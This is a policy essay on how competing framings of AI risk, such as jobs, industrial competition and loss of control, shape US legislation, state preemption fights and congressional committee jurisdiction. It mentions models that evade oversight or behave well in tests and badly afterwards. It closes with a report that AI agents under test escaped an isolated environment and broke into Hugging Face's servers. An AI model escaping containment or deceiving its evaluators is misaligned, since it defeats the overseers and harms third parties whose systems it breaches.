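In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz borrows two terms from economics. Worries are complements if having one tends to strengthen the other, and substitutes if it tends to weaken it. He argues that learning a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make people less afraid of it for the old reasons. Someone who reads that AI may take their job has no cause to conclude that it is safe in other ways, and may start to pay attention to warnings they used to ignore. If he is right, we should expect Hoes and Gilardi's result.

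Mowshowitz allows for an exception when the remedies conflict. If the main danger is that a bad government or a rival nation will control AI, the remedy is to build it first, and building quickly makes loss of control more likely. Remedies for biased hiring software seldom interfere with testing frontier models. If he is right, the industrial image should crowd out loss of control more than the labor image does. Statements by the few members of Congress who take highly capable AI seriously fit this prediction.

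Evidence from 2023 on policy, searches and funding also mostly suggests that attention to one AI risk complements attention to others. After the extinction warnings that spring, President Biden's October executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of powerful models. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

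Google searches are weaker evidence. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Most people who search for copyright are not thinking about AI, and a news event could have driven several kinds of search at once. All of this evidence covers only the first months after the warnings and tests whether attention to extinction risk displaced attention to present harms.

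The critics' argument also has a gap in its logic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, in which talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not make anyone neglect present harms. The same objections apply to the claim that concern about jobs distracts from loss of control.

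Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, once accepted the distraction argument but has dropped it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he separates two versions of it, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks neither has held up, because advocates of AI safety and of AI ethics have gained from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, even though they seldom cooperate. Mowshowitz disagrees about the coalitions. He thinks officials in the Trump administration came to associate the word "safety" with the ethics coalition's causes and then would not listen to warnings about extinction. If he is right, two fears that reinforce each other among voters can still hurt each other politically once they share a label.

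### From individuals to a legislature

People can become more concerned about several AI risks at once, but a legislature has little floor time. Suppose a member of Congress rates the urgency of AI risks from 1 to 10 and gives loss of control a 7 and job loss a 6. After a wave of layoffs, loss of control rises to 7.5 and job loss to 9. An experiment that measured concern would find that the two worries rise together. But if the member can push for only one bill, the layoffs have changed its subject from loss of control to job loss.

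Governments showed the same difference in the autumn of 2023. Biden's executive order had no length limit and covered both kinds of risk. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held days later had only four roundtables on risk, so its organizers had to choose among subjects, whatever the delegates worried about. Three roundtables dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy and human rights. The organizers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms.

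Legislators also hear arguments that most participants in these studies never encountered. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Senator Ted Cruz announced the 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by arguing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style regulations on developers. Most voters in the polls rejected that trade-off. Members of Congress hear this argument repeatedly from colleagues and companies, while participants in an experiment usually read a message once. If that message fails to displace a worry in a survey, the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

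Schiff and Schiff's method could test whether one AI risk distracts lawmakers from another. Researchers could email a briefing on AI layoffs to a random half of state legislative offices and a briefing on an unrelated subject to the rest, then invite every office to several webinars held at the same hour, one of them on loss of control. If the offices sent the layoffs briefing signed up for that webinar less often, the briefing would have displaced interest in loss of control when attention was scarce. If they signed up more often, the briefing would have increased that interest even under those conditions.

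## Which American institutions claim AI: committees, agencies and states

Only states have passed binding American rules for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have done so while Congress has discussed them, so the main dispute over venue has been whether states may regulate AI at all. Opponents of state rules mostly use the industrial image, arguing that a country in a race with China can't work under fifty sets of rules. Since 2025 they have taken that argument to one institution after another, usually moving on after a loss.

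### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a phrase broad enough to cover software that screens tenants. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 260 state legislators from both parties signed an open letter asking the Senate to remove the ban.

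Under a procedure called reconciliation, a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants, a subject within its jurisdiction. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

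On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment after giving up on a compromise with Cruz. She was concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Several Republican governors had written to the majority leader days earlier, in a letter that later entered the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing. No state had a frontier-model law at the time. California's governor signed the first one, which addressed catastrophic risk, that September. Senators concerned about children and musicians had thus preserved the states' ability to pass such a law.

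Supporters of a ban on state AI laws next tried to put it in the annual defense act. On 26 November 2025, Representative Matsui's office (2025) released a letter opposing both any such ban in the act and an executive order that the White House was considering for the same purpose. The letter cited the 99 to 1 vote. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final act.

President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the dispute moved to the courts and the agencies that award grants. New York's governor signed that state's frontier-model law later that month.

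| Attempt | Venue | What states would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Congress, by simple majority | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense act, November–December 2025 | Congress, in a bill that passes every year | Enforcement of AI laws | Leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Justice and Commerce departments, courts | Some broadband money, and any law a court strikes down | Signed |
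| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendation to Congress | Laws on AI development | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Ordinary House bill | Laws on AI development, for three years | Not enacted |

### What the order leaves to the states

The order also asked White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state ones. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions apply only to the draft law, and the order's section on lawsuits has none.

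The order exempts subjects that voters meet in daily life, such as a child's chatbot or an electricity bill, and the state's own purchasing, but not rules for frontier models. Nobody in a state capital has as obvious a claim to the question of whether a model in a company's laboratory evades its developers. The order doesn't single out catastrophic risk for removal, but the subjects it protects have a constituency and catastrophic risk does not.

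A state could still try to reach frontier models through a protected subject. It could buy AI only from developers that publish independent safety tests, but this would not affect developers that don't want the contract or models that companies use only internally. It could require audits of chatbots for harm to minors and later extend them to other dangers, which is roughly the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Control over data centers gives a state power over land, water and electricity but very little over what a model does. The Supreme Court upheld California's nuclear waste law because the state defended it as economic policy. A frontier rule rewritten as procurement or child protection might survive in the same way, with a narrower reach.

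By the time the White House sent Congress its framework in March 2026, the argument for federal control had changed somewhat. According to the framework, AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security, so states shouldn't regulate it. But the White House also advises Congress against creating a new federal regulator and leaves AI to existing agencies, each in its own sector.

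The framework would take authority over frontier models away from the states without assigning it to any particular body. By contrast, when federal courts struck down Minnesota's radiation limits for a nuclear reactor, a federal commission was already setting its own limits. Existing regulators can examine AI used in the sectors they oversee, such as medical devices or lending, but a model that resists correction falls under none of them until it causes damage in a particular sector.

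Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, the largest developers would have federal duties on catastrophic risk. A document from Trahan's office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and says state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

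This bill covers loss of control, the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company that built it. It would establish a federal rule on catastrophic risk in exchange for ending state rules on the same subject.

### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of a single national standard argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect write the rule for the whole country, through legislators whom people elsewhere did not elect. Differing state definitions and reporting deadlines also add legal costs, which small firms can least afford. Senator Ted Cruz made a version of this case in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025) describes his plan to outperform China with minimal regulation, an approach that Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced. IAPP, an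 association of privacy professionals, noted that Cruz modeled his approach on Congress's hands-off treatment of the internet in the 1990s and promised to "prevent needless state over-regulation".

The cost argument is stronger for some laws than for others. A company that sells hiring software to small employers might face dozens of different state rules. Only three states have frontier laws, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same cutoff California uses for its heaviest duties. Firms of that size can afford to comply with three similar statutes.

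A better argument for federal control of frontier rules is that states have limited ability to test models. Testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified knowledge, and state governments have few people cleared to see it. A state can make a company publish its safety plan but would have trouble checking the part that matters most for misuse. This argument supports federal testing, but it doesn't follow that states must give up disclosure rules or whistleblower protections.

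Defenders of state law rely mainly on the record of Congress. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that state lawmakers have protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the bill would turn a floor for state action into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because states had already done more on child safety and consumer protection than it would. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter from Check My Ads, calls parts of the bill worthwhile, including its transparency duties, and says Congress could pass those parts on their own merits.

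So people who worry about loss of control opposed a bill that addresses it, partly to protect laws about other harms. Their opposition would count as bundling if it led to a bill with stronger protections against both kinds of harm. If it leads to no bill, the popular state laws will have helped to hold up a federal rule on catastrophic risk. That is closer to what the crowding-out claim predicts, except that child and consumer protection would take the place of jobs and industry. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes some Democrats moving toward compromise with Republicans in this period and others toward sweeping regulation. Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat who doubts that companies can be left to judge their own releases, told Raw Story (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*) that preemption can make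 sense in the long term.

Some Republican leaders wanted neither the federal government nor the states to act. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would end the country's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). At the end of the month Trump said that leading technology firms had signed an accord to police their own development. Self-regulation makes the companies a venue for deciding AI policy, and the industry's opponents have no part in those decisions.

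### A committee for AI

Congress has struggled for years to decide which committee should handle AI. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which Chuck Schumer convened in 2023, said it was formed because the technology "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". It heard from experts on subjects from agriculture to doomsday scenarios. In 2024 it gave a roadmap to the committees, which kept their jurisdictions.

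Fear of losing control of AI revived the idea of a separate committee in September 2026. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a Senate select committee after a researcher left Anthropic warning of a rush to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. His proposed committee would also have covered workers, children, energy and security. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

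The Democrats' victory in the November elections turned this into a dispute about power inside the Senate. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) begins with young people whose first jobs are disappearing, families with rising energy bills and farmers short of water, before turning to experts' warnings of a catastrophe. Its proposals, however, focus more on the catastrophic risks. Hickenlooper asks for independent evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people in charge, but he makes no separate proposal on jobs.

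The letter uses the labor image to attract attention, but its policies concern misuse and loss of control. It is only one senator's letter, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that talking about jobs leaves no room for catastrophic risk. Hickenlooper also holds the industrial image. Days earlier, Gioino (2026) reported in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* his view that the country should race China and regulate frontier models the way it regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes.

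Van Hollen proposed a joint committee with members from both chambers. It would take evidence from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation on the wide effects of AI, while existing committees kept their oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His agenda included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, shutdown mechanisms, a ban on self-improvement that lets AI evade human control, and protections for workers. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert agency that advised Congress until 1995.

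Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, both objected to a new committee. They disagree about most things, but each is a leading member of a standing committee that would have to share subjects and witnesses with the new one. Based on agenda research, one would expect such members to resist, whatever their party. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on AI legislation covering national security, workers and consumers. On 1 December Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader over Van Hollen (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). The contest was about much more than AI, and Schumer could still create a select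 committee.

A new committee's influence would depend on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can write bills, while its Special Committee on Aging can only investigate and report. Hickenlooper asked for a committee with "power and resources" that would complement the existing ones, which leaves open whether it could send a bill to the floor. A committee that could only investigate would add to the many hearings already being held.

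If one committee had sole authority over AI bills, its members could shut out competing views. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that authority over reactors, and critics of the industry made no progress until they took their case to other committees. If the members of an AI committee cared most about catastrophic risk, they could advance a frontier-model bill without bargaining with several chairs. If a later majority filled the committee with members eager for growth, they could use the same authority to keep testing requirements from reaching a floor vote.

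### Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security

Sponsors of frontier-model bills have also chosen different departments for oversight. Roll Call's September article covers three bipartisan proposals, each giving the job to a different department.

| Sponsors | Department | Its main task | What the department is used to looking for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Commerce | Oversee developers' public safety frameworks | Technical standards, exports, business conditions |
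| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy | Test advanced models, including for loss of control | Weapons hazards, laboratory science |
| Lieu and Moran | Homeland Security | Order a dangerous model shut down | Attacks and emergencies |

Trahan preferred Commerce because she wanted the public to be able to follow the government's work on AI safety, and she did not want national security agencies to run it. Openness would help outside researchers and state officials notice when a company's safety plan is weak. But the department's job is to help American business, and it already promotes AI exports. It will also be under attack from some of the Democrats who would have to trust it with new powers. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised to investigate the chip maker Nvidia and the department's conduct (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

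The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so unlike Commerce it has people who can judge whether a model reveals weapons knowledge, and computers large enough for serious tests. Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the bill's sponsors, described the bill to Raw Story as a modest way of tracking national security risks, although its text explicitly includes loss of control. However, the department could classify what it finds, which is what Trahan feared. It also inherited much of the work of the Atomic Energy Commission, and since late 2025 it has led a federal program to speed up science with AI. Having the department both build and test AI would repeat the arrangement that Congress broke up in 1974.

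The Homeland Security bill from Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas focuses on the point when a model has already become dangerous. It requires a "kill switch", the remedy closest to the loss-of-control image because it assumes someone may need to stop the system. An emergency agency may be worse at noticing slow-developing problems, such as a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Giving the department this role would also involve an unrelated dispute, since political objections to its cybersecurity agency have helped delay long-term renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

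### Did any venue drop a risk because of its remit?

The three bills show little sign of jurisdiction capture. Each covers, in some way, the risk of a model escaping control, whichever department its sponsors chose. But the text of a bill shows only what its sponsors intended, and no department has yet had to decide which tests to fund.

In 2024 more than 45 organizations asked Congress to make the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute permanent. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they warned that without the institute the United States "risks ceding leadership to other countries". They were using the industrial image of AI to win support for safety testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it would study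 but did not mention loss of control. The change of president explains this omission better than the department's remit does, because the institute was in the same department before and after.

The reviews that federal agencies carry out before a model's release also lean toward misuse. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, made them voluntary, and they concentrate on cybersecurity. In August, Senator Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Reviewers charged with protecting the country's computers will look for a model's skill at breaking into them. That skill also matters if the model acts on its own, so cybersecurity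 reviews may produce some of the evidence on loss of control.

Congressional committees visibly narrow AI to particular issues. *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page guide for congressional staff from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic AI risk, lists hearings on intellectual property as the key action for the House Judiciary Committee, which has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. In the Senate, the labor committee's employment panel has discussed AI as a question of jobs and how to measure them, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports a bipartisan push there for better data. *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), the printed record of the Senate Commerce Committee's September 2025 hearing on the president's AI plan, shows that the hearing was held in a subcommittee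 on science, manufacturing and competitiveness.

None of these committees had the subject to itself. The Judiciary subcommittee that dealt with copyright also took evidence on whether Congress should override state AI laws. Individual senators work in several venues and frame AI differently as they move between them. Warner uses his seat on the Intelligence Committee to press the administration about frontier models. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes his proposal with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, for a commission on AI's effects on work. Cruz resists regulation but has joined Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, in proposing a commission on AI and human dignity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* specifies that the commission would have no power to regulate.

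Who chairs a committee seems to matter more than its formal jurisdiction. The Commerce Committee took up the bill for a permanent safety institute in 2024, when its chair was Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Under Cruz, it reworked the House's ban on state AI laws to keep it in the budget bill, and Cruz proposed letting companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The committee's jurisdiction was the same under both chairs. In September 2026, Cantwell asked on the Senate floor for independent testing, while Cruz said his committee was working toward a markup and wondered whether the two parties could agree.

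## Which AI bills pass and which stall in the United States

Congress has enacted very little AI law under any policy image. By February 2026 it had passed one of the 145 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. The first to become law, the Take It Down Act, covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. With so few enacted laws to compare, the crowding-out claim has to be judged on how far the other bills got and on the states, which pass far more AI laws.

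### How far each bill got

The table draws on the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers more than a hundred federal bills up to 3 August, and adds later events. Steptoe lists a bill as "introduced" until a full chamber passes it, even if a committee has approved it.

| Bill | Main image | What it does or would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
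| Take It Down Act | Deepfakes | Makes publishing such images a crime; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of notice | Law, May 2025 |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Misuse | Orders yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI | Passed House, November 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Deepfakes | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed Senate, January 2026 |
| AI for Main Street Act | Industrial | Offers small firms training in AI | Passed House, January 2026 |
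| Small Business AI Advancement Act | Industrial | Develops AI resources for small firms | Passed House, February 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Child protection | Among much else, makes chatbots tell minors that they are not people | Passed House, June 2026 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Energy costs | Asks states to consider charging data centers for the power costs they cause | Passed House, September 2026 |
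| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Labor | Makes large employers report AI-related layoffs | Introduced |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Labor | Studies AI's effects on the workforce | Introduced |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Misuse and loss of control | Has the Energy Department test advanced models | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Makes developers keep the means to shut a model down | Introduced, July 2026 |
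| FRONTIER Act | Misuse and loss of control | Requires safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Several | Combines frontier rules with workforce, education and fraud measures | Draft, June 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | AI safety | Would set broad safety rules | Outline, November 2026 |

No bill on loss of control has passed either chamber. The misuse bill that passed the House would have the Homeland Security Department produce a yearly assessment, but it requires nothing of AI developers. The industrial bills that passed are also small. Most of the bills that advanced have few opponents in Congress and cost the largest AI companies little. Those two facts would explain the pattern about as well as the policy images of AI behind the bills do.

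A lack of House floor time probably isn't what stalls the frontier bills. The House often suspends its rules to pass uncontroversial bills, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. A bill that divides the parties can't pass that way, so a small-business bill that does isn't taking floor time from a model-testing bill.

### Labor bills are stalling too

Labor bills do not seem to have stalled the safety bills by taking their place, because most of the labor bills have not passed either. Steptoe lists ten bills on employment and companies' own use of AI. By August two had passed the House, and both help small businesses use AI, which puts them closer to the industrial image. The other eight, including a tax credit for training workers, a limit on employers' reliance on automated decisions, and the layoff-reporting bill, had not. In February Legis1 described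 workforce training as rare common ground between the parties, yet neither of two new bills on it had a hearing scheduled.

The layoff-reporting bill should have been among the easiest to pass, because it has sponsors from both parties and would only require companies to report information. One of its Senate sponsors, Josh Hawley, also sponsors the model-testing bill and a bill that would make chatbots verify users' ages. The Senate has passed none of the three, so the layoff-reporting bill has not passed at the expense of the model-testing bill.

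This is good evidence that federal labor bills are not replacing other AI bills, but weaker evidence that concern about jobs is not drawing attention away from other AI risks, since members of Congress can spend months talking about jobs without passing anything.

State legislatures are a better test because they do pass labor bills. The table lists the main frontier-model laws and some of the bills on AI at work.

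| State bill | Image | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773, on AI bias in employment | Labor | Signed, August 2024 |
| California SB 1047, on frontier models | Misuse and loss of control | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53, on frontier models | Misuse and loss of control | Signed, September 2025 |
| California SB 7, on AI in discipline and firing | Labor | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, on frontier models | Misuse and loss of control | Signed, December 2025 |
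| Illinois frontier-model law | Misuse and loss of control | Enacted, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI evaluators and auditors | Safety | Signed, September 2026 |
| California SB 947, on AI in discipline and firing | Labor | Signed, September 2026 |

Illinois passed its law on AI at work two years before its frontier law, so the first did not end the legislature's interest in AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a labor bill two weeks after signing a safety bill, then signed both kinds in the same month a year later. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four batches of bills he signed that September: two on evaluators and auditors, 13 on children online, seven on data centers, and 13 more on AI, including the one on firing. He also vetoed several bills that unions wanted, including one restricting the replacement of mental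 health workers with AI.

California enacted 35 technology bills in a month, so its legislature clearly had enough floor time for bills on both workers and safety. But that legislature sits for most of the year under one-party control, and few states could match its output.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, shows how industrial arguments can affect safety provisions. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and named the harms it was meant to prevent, including weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm by a model acting largely on its own. The original text therefore included both catastrophic images of AI. It also included an industrial provision, a public computing cluster called CalCompute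 for researchers and start-ups.

Companies and investors argued that the bill would drive AI development out of California. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, dropped criminal penalties, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it, warning that engineers and companies would leave the state. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, urged Newsom to veto it.

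The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his main objection was about safety. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill made no distinction based on whether a system was making critical decisions.

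Labor arguments had little part in the veto, although the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. That month he signed two bills that protect performers from digital copies of themselves, but in the same week as the veto he rejected a Teamsters-backed bill that would have kept human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. Newsom also pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month. This was a kind of vehicle substitution claim, because he was presenting other AI laws as proof that the state was acting. Most of those laws were about deepfakes, labeling and children, and few would have bound frontier model developers.

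Newsom then asked a group of academics for recommendations. In their June 2025 report, they favored transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and he expanded it in line with the report. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
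|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
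| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk, but it drops most of the preventive duties in SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, which is closest to the loss-of-control image. Arguments about industry weakened the safety provisions but then helped the remaining ones pass, because Newsom presented SB 53 as proof that regulation could coexist with a growing AI industry.

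New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

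SB 813, one of the two evaluator laws of September 2026, restores some of what SB 1047 lost by setting up a way for California to certify independent evaluators of AI. But counting only whether a state has a frontier law would miss the earlier losses and treat California and New York as simple successes for images of AI as a catastrophic risk.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried bundling at the federal level. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), their June draft of the act incorporated provisions from several existing bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, education, the workforce, fraud, whistleblowers and energy use in data centers. The draft also included rules for frontier developers.

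Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee them, with $300 million over three years. The audit rules and the draft's ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

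The labor provisions did not win union support. They funded research on AI's effects on jobs but gave workers no new rights, and unions' worry about the ban on state laws outweighed their approval of the research. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also opposed it. This is the clearest case of labor interests holding up a bill on catastrophic risk, although they objected to the ban on state laws, not to the audits.

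The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far at governing frontier models but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the next version moved toward both. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The act omits the draft's workforce and education provisions.

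According to Steptoe's summary, the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and license the outside organizations that check them. Large developers would face a yearly audit. The largest would also have to retain one of the licensed organizations, which would report at least every six months and alert the Secretary of Commerce to any model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Companies that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. The bill would preempt new state obligations about transparency on catastrophic risk, but not all state regulation of AI development.

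The safety provisions became stronger after the sponsors separated them from the labor ones. Combining them had added subjects to the draft without attracting enough supporters. The power to suspend a model also goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act as signed, and further than SB 1047, which left that decision mainly to developers and the courts.

The bill's sponsors still drew on the industrial image of AI to argue for it. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. His Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stresses that it applies to only a handful of companies. These arguments narrowed the bill's scope and gave Republicans a reason to sign on to it.

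Support grew over the summer. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models. By mid-September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But in the same week Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support.

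Other bills were also waiting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bills that committees approved in June include another of Obernolte's, which would put the Commerce Department's AI center into permanent law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This backlog suggests that AI bills struggle to get from committee to the floor, whatever their subject.

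### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident resembles the focusing events in Birkland's study of disasters because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow, although the damage was small compared with an oil spill.

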